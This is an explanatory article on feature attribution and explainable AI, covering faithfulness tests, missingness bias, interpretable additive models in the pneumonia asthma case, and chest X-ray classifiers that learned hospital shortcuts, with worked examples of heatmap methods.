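# Using feature attribution and other explanations to check a model's reasoning before acting on it

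## What an attribution is and what a check before acting requires

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a score for how much it contributed. Doctors, engineers and investors look at such scores before they act. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of MyRiskSurgery, a tool that estimates the risk of complications after an operation. Physicians used it to work through eight to ten cases, on questions such as kidney injury and admission to intensive care. Next to its estimates, the tool displayed the three inputs that contributed most. A physician who sees a high estimate must decide whether to hold an intensive-care bed, and she has only those three inputs to explain the estimate.

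Each input to the model, such as a blood pressure value, a pixel, a sensor reading or a financial ratio, is a feature. The score given to a feature is its attribution. For an image, software usually shows the attributions as a heatmap, with colour drawn over the pixels. A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many inputs. Most explanations are post hoc, meaning that people compute them after training, for a model that nobody can read directly.

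An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that she takes for the model's real grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because legal consequences follow from what the judge believes about the model. A reader usually hopes to catch a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but that the model should not rely on. For example, one image classifier learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that appeared on the horse pictures.

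### From printed rules to computed scores

Programs have explained their reasoning to doctors since the early 1970s, when Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN. MYCIN was an expert system (a program that draws conclusions from hand-written rules) for identifying the bacteria behind severe infections and recommending antibiotics. When it prompted a physician for information, the physician could ask why, and the program printed the rule it was evaluating. It could also list the rules that had led to a diagnosis. Faithfulness was hardly an issue because each explanation was a record of the computation.

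A trained neural network has no such rules to print. Researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks in the 1990s, and in the 2010s public concern about bias in criminal sentencing and credit decisions made the problem more urgent. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, announced a programme on explainable AI in May 2017. Several of the most widely used methods, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, date from 2016 and 2017. All three are post hoc methods, which now dominate. Of the 31 clinical studies that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed, more than 80% used post hoc methods.

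### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model starts from 10 points of risk. It adds 0.4 points for each year of age and 15 for each mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. It subtracts 0.1 points for each mmHg of systolic blood pressure. A patient aged 70 with creatinine of 2.0 and blood pressure of 110 gets 10 + 28 + 30 − 11 = 57 points.

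How much of the 57 is due to creatinine? The question has no answer until one says what the patient is to be compared with. The comparison value is the reference value, or baseline, and for a linear model the contribution of a feature is

contribution = weight × (value − reference value).

The table works this out for two references, an average surgical patient and a typical patient on a kidney ward.

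| Feature | Weight | This patient | Average surgical patient | Contribution | Kidney-ward patient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.4 | 70 | 50 | +8 | 75 | −2 |
| Creatinine | 15 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +15 | 2.4 | −6 |
| Blood pressure | −0.1 | 110 | 130 | +2 | 110 | 0 |
| Output | | 57 | 32 | +25 | 65 | −8 |

In both cases the contributions sum to the difference between the patient's output and the reference output, a property called completeness. But for the same model and patient, creatinine is the main reason for alarm when the reference is the average surgical patient and the main reassurance when it is the kidney-ward patient. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, hold that this dependence on the reference is correct behaviour and becomes a fault only when someone leaves the reference unstated or presents one set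 of scores as the only one. They cite earlier work in which switching the reference from zero to the mean could reverse the sign of the attribution for most features. A physician who reads "creatinine: +15" therefore needs to know which reference was used.

Most models in use are not linear, and their features can interact, so an attribution method also needs a rule for dividing credit between features. Methods differ in the rule they use. For example, a model might add 10 points only if a patient is over 65 and also has creatinine above 1.5. For a patient who meets both conditions, removing either one removes all 10 points, so a method that scores features by removing them one at a time would assign 10 points to each, or 20 in total.

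### Kinds of explanation

Some models are readable by design. A person can inspect the weights of a linear model or follow the branches of a small decision tree. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that claims of readability need testing. Many researchers treated attention weights, the numbers some language models use to weigh the words of a text against each other, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on this.

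Perturbation methods alter or blank out features and record how the output changes. LIME, for instance, fits a small linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of one input. Gradient methods compute the slope of the output with respect to each feature, which can mislead where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. A slope-based score at that point makes the one feature that matters look irrelevant. Shapley values, from a 1953 paper in game theory, average what a feature adds across all combinations of the other features.

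Other explanations give no scores. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. A system can also show similar past cases and their outcomes for the reader to compare. Language models can write reasons in prose, and these are often very plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that when developers train a separate text generator on human-written explanations, nothing guarantees that its text is faithful. Researchers also trace a network's internal computation by altering intermediate values to see which ones the output depends on.

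Attribution methods that people treat as interchangeable often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six such methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order. They recommend first checking whether the methods used the same reference and the same definition of removing a feature, because otherwise the disagreement reflects those choices rather than anything about the model.

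### Three conditions for a useful check

The physician's list of three features works as a check only if it is faithful to the model's reasoning, it would look different for a sound model than for an unsound one, and she reads it correctly and lets it affect what she does. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two hold.

Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case in which an explanation fails only at faithfulness. A system highlights parts of a text to explain its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and they make better decisions as a result. But the highlighted text played no part in the computation. The highlights help users spot errors without showing them why the model produced its output, so users can't tell what to repair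 or whether the highlights will still indicate errors on next year's texts.

Suppose two hospitals each train the surgical model on their own records. At one, the creatinine field holds the value from before the operation. At the other, staff overwrote it with the latest value, which for many patients was measured after the complication had begun. The second hospital's model has learned to recognise kidney failure that is already under way, and it will fail on patients who have not yet had surgery. Creatinine is at the top of the list for both models, and both lists are faithful. A physician can correctly conclude from either list that the model relied on creatinine, but she cannot tell from the lists which model to trust.

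Even when an attribution is faithful, the reader can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose an unsound model relies on a code for the referring hospital, and a faithful list ranks that code first, where a sound model's list would rank creatinine first. A physician who assumes that the hospital sends sicker patients will accept the estimate anyway. Or she may take "creatinine: +15" to mean that lowering creatinine would lower the patient's risk by 15 points. Sarpong and Commey found causal readings like this in published applied papers. An attribution describes the model's output relative to a reference, and showing what treatment does to a patient requires separate evidence.

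Good explanations do not rule out such errors. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated classifier's decisions from heatmaps, a test of understanding known as forward simulation. The researchers had built the data and the classifier, so they knew exactly which part of each input decided the outcome. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants predicted well above chance. Across the study, some participants who made accurate predictions described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used.

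### How researchers measure faithfulness

Faithfulness can't be checked against known correct answers because, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would not need an attribution. Tests are therefore indirect. The most common one, deletion, replaces the features one after another, highest score first, and tracks how fast the output falls. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred input and puts the features back in the same order. Both tests measure the area under the resulting curve, and a good ranking has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get its final figure.

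The linear model shows why the test is reasonable and where it is weak. Replacing the patient's values with those of the average surgical patient, in the order creatinine, age, blood pressure, lowers the output from 57 to 42, 34 and then 32. In the opposite order the output falls more slowly, to 55, 47 and then 32, so the ranking with creatinine on top scores better. But with kidney-ward values as the replacement, starting with creatinine raises the output to 63 and then 65, while starting with blood pressure leaves it at 57 before it rises to 59 and then 65. The ranking with blood pressure on top now scores better because it has the smaller area under the curve.

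Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general result of this kind for linear models. One group of attribution methods is optimal if deletion sets features to zero, and another is optimal if it adds random noise. They then scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs with a standard image classifier, and the ranking under deletion changed with the replacement they chose. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of its score built up while the pictures were still far from anything in the training data. No existing replacement they tried both removed the information and kept the picture realistic.

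This is a serious difficulty for any method or test that works by removal. An ordinary image classifier cannot accept a hole in a picture, so "removed" pixels are replaced with black or grey ones, and the model's output may then be a response to the replacements. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, a standard network, ResNet-50, got the class wrong whichever parts they chose. With the black squares scattered at random, its output was "crossword puzzle". Over many images, once a quarter of the picture was black, the outputs were largely unrelated to the original subject.

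The same researchers applied a deletion test to LIME explanations. They compared a network's own explanations with those from a network of the same type trained from a different random start, those from a different type of network, and random ones. Deleting features according to any of the four changed the network's predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not be used to distinguish real explanations from random ones. They also tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as separate patches, so they could leave patches out altogether. In that test, the model's own explanations scored best.

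Medical models have the same weakness. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a classifier that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. An attribution computed from those outputs would count the irrelevant regions as evidence of a tumour. Researchers have tried filling the gaps with realistic content, retraining the model on masked inputs and changing its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues instead fit a small linear correction to the model's output scores, so that its prediction for a masked input matches its prediction for the intact one. This often worked as well as the more demanding methods, or better.

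The bias also affects tabular data. On two medical datasets, the built-in handling of missing values in XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, made it worse. Replacing values one at a time can also produce impossible patients, such as one with a child's age and a pensioner's medical history.

Hooker and colleagues tried to keep the unfamiliar look of altered images from distorting the test. Their procedure, remove and retrain, replaces the highest-scoring pixels throughout the training and test images and then trains a new model from scratch. If those pixels mattered, the new model should do badly. As a control, they replaced 90% of the pixels at random in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell from 76.68% on clean images to 0.5% without retraining, but a retrained model reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images' unfamiliar look. By this test,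 several popular methods did no better than a random ranking, though two that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

Retraining introduces its own validity problem, because the model being tested is no longer the one the physician uses. A related problem arises when features are redundant. If the records contain both creatinine and urea, which tend to rise together in kidney failure, a new model trained without creatinine can use urea instead, and creatinine will then seem to have hardly mattered to the old model.

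A heatmap's score can also improve without the heatmap containing any more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred heatmaps, which cannot add such information, and the score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed area seems to be the reason. On a set of bird photographs, deleting half the pixels at random points left a retrained model at 71% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it at 28%.

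Another approach compares the attribution with a known answer, for instance by checking whether the hottest part of a heatmap falls inside a box a person drew around the object. This mostly measures plausibility. If a model recognises horses by a copyright tag, a faithful heatmap should highlight the tag, so it would score badly against a box around the horse. Researchers can avoid this problem by building artificial data in which they control what decides the label. Even then, as Baer and colleagues note, high accuracy does not prove that the model uses the intended feature, and overlap and deletion scores can conflict for the same explanation.

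In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found little consistency in how researchers calculate faithfulness measures for heatmaps, and showed that these differences can significantly change the result. The measures could also be statistically unreliable on individual heatmaps, which matters to a physician who has only one heatmap to check for the patient being treated.

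"Faithful" covers several properties. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a study of features inside a language model, scored separately how well attributions identified the important features and the direction of their effects. Local attributions kept their advantage over global ones on direction, but lost it on importance once the analysis accounted for how active the features were. The attributions also recovered an emotional tone that experimenters had inserted into a text (0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but could not locate one they had deleted (0.52 and 0.51). If this holds more widely, which is still an open question, a list of contributing features will be a poor guide to what is missing from a case.

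Jacovi and Goldberg think the search for strictly faithful explanations will fail, because an explanation simplifies the model and must depart from it on some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use. Faithfulness is hardly in doubt for the linear model in the table, because anyone with the weights and the reference values can recompute every contribution by hand.

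## A pneumonia risk model that ranked asthma patients as safer

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how medical researchers in the mid-1990s chose a linear model over a more accurate neural network because they could understand how it made its predictions. They were comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one of two datasets, the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

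The researchers also tried a system that learned readable if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was really in the records, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the researchers wanted a score for deciding whom to admit, before anyone had received that care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthma patients home, where their risk is much higher than average.

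Testing the model on held-out data (records kept back from training) could not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also gone to intensive care, so the rule made predictions for them more accurate. More records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern. Exposing the error from outcomes alone would have required withholding intensive care from some asthma patients, which would be unethical. In a talk about the case, Caruana (2017) said that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, would not be safe to use until an expert could understand and edit it.

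The team knew several ways to repair the neural network, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They abandoned the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma effect, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

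### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets two decades later with a generalized additive model. This kind of model replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve. Their version also has terms for pairs of features:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. β₀ is a starting value, the same for everyone, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for features i and j together, which software can draw as a coloured grid. If every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the formula is logistic regression.

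The software builds the curves from many small decision trees. Each tree uses one feature to predict the model's remaining errors, and the software adds the tree's output to that feature's curve. The researchers repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, which also gave them error bars. The software then searched for pairs of features that explained the errors still left, and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) are a widely used current version of this design.

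Each curve is shifted so that its average over the training patients is zero. Every patient is therefore compared with the same baseline, and a positive value means more risk than average. The contributions are exact because the model computes its output by adding up the values from each curve. It also needs no separate rule for dividing credit among features. For example, if risk rises only when a patient is both old and short of breath, the extra risk can appear in the surface for that pair of features.

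The dataset had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and a training set of 195,901 patients. The table gives each model's AUC on both tasks.

| Model | Pneumonia death | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
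| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs performed best on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. The comparison did not include a new neural network. Neural networks from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia patients, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

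Asthma again appeared to lower risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. No one on the 1990s project had noticed the latter two effects. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because staff had entered normal rates as 0, leaving no values between 40 and 120 in the data.

### One patient worked through

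The numbers below are illustrative, except for the starting value of −2.2, which corresponds to a death rate of about 10%, and the +0.20 for age 82, which Caruana and colleagues report from their age curve.

| Term | This patient | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −2.20 |
| Age | 82 | +0.20 |
| Breathing rate | 40 per minute | +0.50 |
| Urea in the blood | high | +0.30 |
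| Age and breathing rate together | | +0.10 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.40 |
| All other terms | average | 0.00 |
| Total | | −1.50 |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or 18%. If the hospital admits patients above 20%, this woman goes home. Deleting the asthma term raises the total to −1.10 and the probability to 25%, so the hospital admits her. If an expert instead changes the term to +0.40, the probability is 33%. The contributions add up in log odds, not percentage points, so the same −0.40 that lowers this patient's risk by 7 points would lower an average patient's risk by only 3.

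Caruana and colleagues suggest listing a patient's terms from the largest increase in risk to the largest decrease. Asthma would come last on this woman's list, and a display of the top three would leave it out. A physician who saw only such displays could miss the error for years. Someone who reads all 56 terms before the hospital starts using the model will see the asthma term, but will recognize the error only if they know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, since the curve would look just as tidy if the effect were real.

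### Editing the curves

Because the terms are separate, an expert can change one without changing the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making these edits. Users can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, force it to rise steadily or delete it. The tool shows how each change affects accuracy, overall and for subgroups, and records the change so users can undo it.

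The researchers and a physician used the tool to edit the pneumonia model. They removed the asthma effect and smoothed a sudden rise in risk around age 86. Predicted risk also dropped steeply after age 100, to the level of patients about 30 years younger. The drop may have occurred because there were few patients that old, or because people who live that long are more resilient. The physician did not want to deny care to very old people on such evidence, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, and among the 28 patients affected by the edit, the model wrongly classed two more survivors as likely deaths.

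### The case for readable models only

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the pneumonia team's choice should be the rule. She says people should make high-stakes decisions with models that are readable by design, instead of relying on post hoc explanations of models that are not.

Her central argument is that an explanation simpler than the model cannot be fully faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold this, and she adds that the reader cannot tell where the explanation is wrong. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce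 the scores fairly well even if COMPAS does not use race.

This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the model, as ProPublica's did. A Shapley value summarizes the model's own outputs, but even a correctly computed one can give the reader too little information. Rudin makes this complaint about heatmaps. She shows one photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. They show which part of the picture the network uses but not how it uses it.

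She also has practical reasons. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of defendants will have an error in their record. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts rearrest about as well. A judge who could read the model would see that it ignores how serious the current charge is, and could allow for that.

Finally, Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the features are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team found mistakes in the data more easily because they could read the models, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

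### Objections

An additive model needs features that mean something individually, as a creatinine level does. The brightness of a single pixel doesn't qualify, because a tumour can appear anywhere in the picture. Words are a similar problem because their meaning depends on the words around them. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images and that readability is harder to define there. She proposes building some readability into the networks, for instance by having them base their predictions on similar cases. That would still give the reader much less than a curve showing a feature's exact contribution.

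Curves can be hard to interpret when features are correlated. The pneumonia data contain both urea and creatinine. If the two always rose together, a model that gives +0.30 to high urea and +0.10 to high creatinine would make the same predictions as one that gives them +0.60 and −0.20. Both sets of contributions describe their models exactly, but the second makes high creatinine look good for the patient. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of features correlated with it. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that additive models with similar accuracy can have visibly different curves. Correlation also makes a model harder to repair. The curve for chronic lung disease may include some of the benefit of intensive care, in which case deleting the asthma term removes only part of the error.

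Experts can also remove an effect that the model should keep. Wang and colleagues came close to doing this with a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in children. They wanted to smooth the curve for breathing rate, but the simplest choice, a straight line, would have erased a plateau that probably reflected children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast without having sepsis. The team chose a gentler correction instead.

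Users may disagree about whether an effect is an error. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model that rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay. Five found this plausible, since such people may have little experience with loans, but two of the five raised the curve anyway. One of the two did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another participant worried that the tool would let people add whatever relationship they liked.

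Held-out accuracy cannot settle these disagreements, because it can fall after a good edit as well as a bad one. The asthma term improved predictions of who would die under the care hospitals were already giving. An editor therefore has to know how the risk score will be used, because the term would belong in a model that forecasts deaths under that care but is dangerous in one used to decide who receives care.

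### What readable models cost in accuracy

Recent comparisons of accuracy are mixed. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and set up a public leaderboard for models of tabular data. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected 10 wins for every loss. Since a win can be narrow, it also reports how much lower the best method's error was than each method's own, averaged across datasets. *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the formula as (error − best error) / error. The figures below show each method's best listed setting and come from a later copy of the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), a developer's report on a competing model.

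| Method | Elo | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained on tables) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM (additive) | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |

By these ratings, boosted trees should beat an EBM on about 71% of datasets, though usually not by much. Kumo-Tabular should beat an EBM on about 98%. Rudin's claim that there is little difference holds up much better against boosted trees than against pretrained models like Kumo-Tabular, which did not exist when she was writing. The EBM also trailed boosted trees by less when predicting a category, such as death or survival, than when predicting a number.

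Other work is more favourable to readable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite an earlier comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability, although that comparison used a narrower set of datasets. They tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but no black-box models. EBMs were among the best at predicting numbers, while no method was reliably best at predicting categories. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features. The gap may also narrow because researchers have begun to pretrain additive models too. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel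 Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained additive model that estimates all the curves for a new dataset in a single pass.

An average over 51 datasets is weak evidence of how models will compare on any one hospital's records. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much a more complex one improves on it. On the pneumonia data, random forests and boosted trees were no more accurate than the additive model. If a black box is more accurate, the hospital still has to ask why, because these comparisons measure accuracy on held-out data, and the asthma rule improved that accuracy.

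## Chest X-ray classifiers that relied on markers instead of disease

An additive model like the pneumonia team's does not suit X-rays, because a neural network receives each image as about 50,000 pixels. People who check such a network usually look at a heatmap. Researchers who work on shortcuts still cite two studies of chest X-rays, from 2018 and 2020, in which networks did well on held-out images for reasons that had little to do with disease.

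### Pneumonia models and the hospital behind the image

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

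A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the 0.931 overstated how well the network detected disease, since it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It scored higher on the mixture because the hospital a patient came from strongly predicted the diagnosis. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861.

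The network could only use this if it could identify the hospital from the image. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps were hottest in the corners of the images and on the metal tokens that technicians place beside a patient to mark left or right.

They then built five training sets, each with 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The sets had the same overall pneumonia rate and differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

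| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from familiar sources and the worse it did on images from Indiana. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers varied only that link and measured the effect. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the pattern holds in both directions.

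Training at a single hospital does not necessarily remove the problem. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

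### COVID-19 cases from one source, everyone else from another

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network using the same approach to data. The positive cases came from a public collection of 408 images, mostly of COVID-19 cases, gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. Nearly all the negative cases came from a set of 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. Anything that differed between the two sources, such as the lettering, the cropping or the way patients stood, therefore matched the diagnosis almost perfectly, so a network could score well by identifying the source of an X-ray without using any signs of disease in the lungs.

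The researchers also assembled what they expected to be a cleaner dataset from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 COVID-19 images from the regional hospital system. A network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. A network trained on the Spanish images had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset, so drawing all the images from one region had not helped it generalize. DeGrave and colleagues write that the first network lost half its performance, meaning that its margin over the 0.5 AUC of guessing fell from 0.49 to 0.26.

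A fall in performance like this can have other causes. An overly complex network seems an unlikely cause, because simpler ones did no better on outside data. The two datasets may also have defined the disease differently, since scientific papers tend to print X-rays with obvious signs, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

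Other groups found similar failures. *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* describes networks for separating COVID-19 images from normal ones. When the normal test images came from a different collection than the normal training images, one network's specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly cleared) was 0.00, and it was 0.01 when the two collections were swapped. The network still caught 96% of the COVID-19 cases, which is consistent with it labeling any unfamiliar image as COVID-19. Performance can also fall without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer.

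These models probably harmed few patients, if any. In a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave judged their clinical use to be "rare or nonexistent" because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. Several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether anyone used it for patient care.

### How heatmap methods work

The simplest heatmap shows each pixel's gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel. But the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the image, so it is misleading where the output has levelled off.

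Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up gradients on the way from a reference image to the actual one. If x is the image, x′ the reference and f the network's output, the attribution of pixel i is

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here α runs from 0 (the reference image) to 1 (the actual image). The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the formula multiplies it by the change in the pixel's value from the reference image to the actual one.

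The model f = x₁ × x₂ outputs 6 for the input (2, 3). The gradient there is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so multiplying each gradient by its input's value gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients instead averages each gradient along the straight line from the reference (0, 0) to the input, whose points are (2α, 3α) for α from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ on that line is 3α, which averages 1.5, and 1.5 × 2 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and 1 × 3 = 3. The shares add up to 6, as completeness requires. With (1, 1) as the reference, the shares would be 2 and 3, which add up to 5 because the output at the reference is already 1.

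Choosing a reference image is difficult for X-rays. If the reference is black, every black pixel in the X-ray scores zero, however the network uses it, because it doesn't differ from the reference. Air-filled lungs are among the darkest parts of a chest X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues used an extension called Expected Gradients, which averages the result over many reference images, in this case COVID-negative X-rays from the training data. Their heatmaps therefore show why the output for one patient differs from the output for typical negative patients.

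*MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) calls Grad-CAM the most common method in medical imaging. Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead of on pixels. This layer produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the output with respect to every cell of a map and averages these gradients to get that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero. For example, if two maps have weights of 0.5 and −1, a cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. A cell where the values are 2 and 3 gets −2, which becomes 0.

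Finally, the software stretches the grid to cover the image, which is why Grad-CAM is coarse. The X-ray networks that Zech and colleagues trained reduce a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Blending the colours between cells makes the heatmap look more precise than it is. Blake and colleagues mention a brain-scan network whose last grid was 3 × 3 × 3 for a 120 × 120 × 120 scan, too small to be clinically useful.

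Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. The user covers a patch of the image, records how far the output falls, then moves the patch and repeats. If hiding a patch lowers a tumour score from 0.9 to 0.3, that patch gets an attribution of 0.6. The result depends on what covers the patch, because of the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues described.

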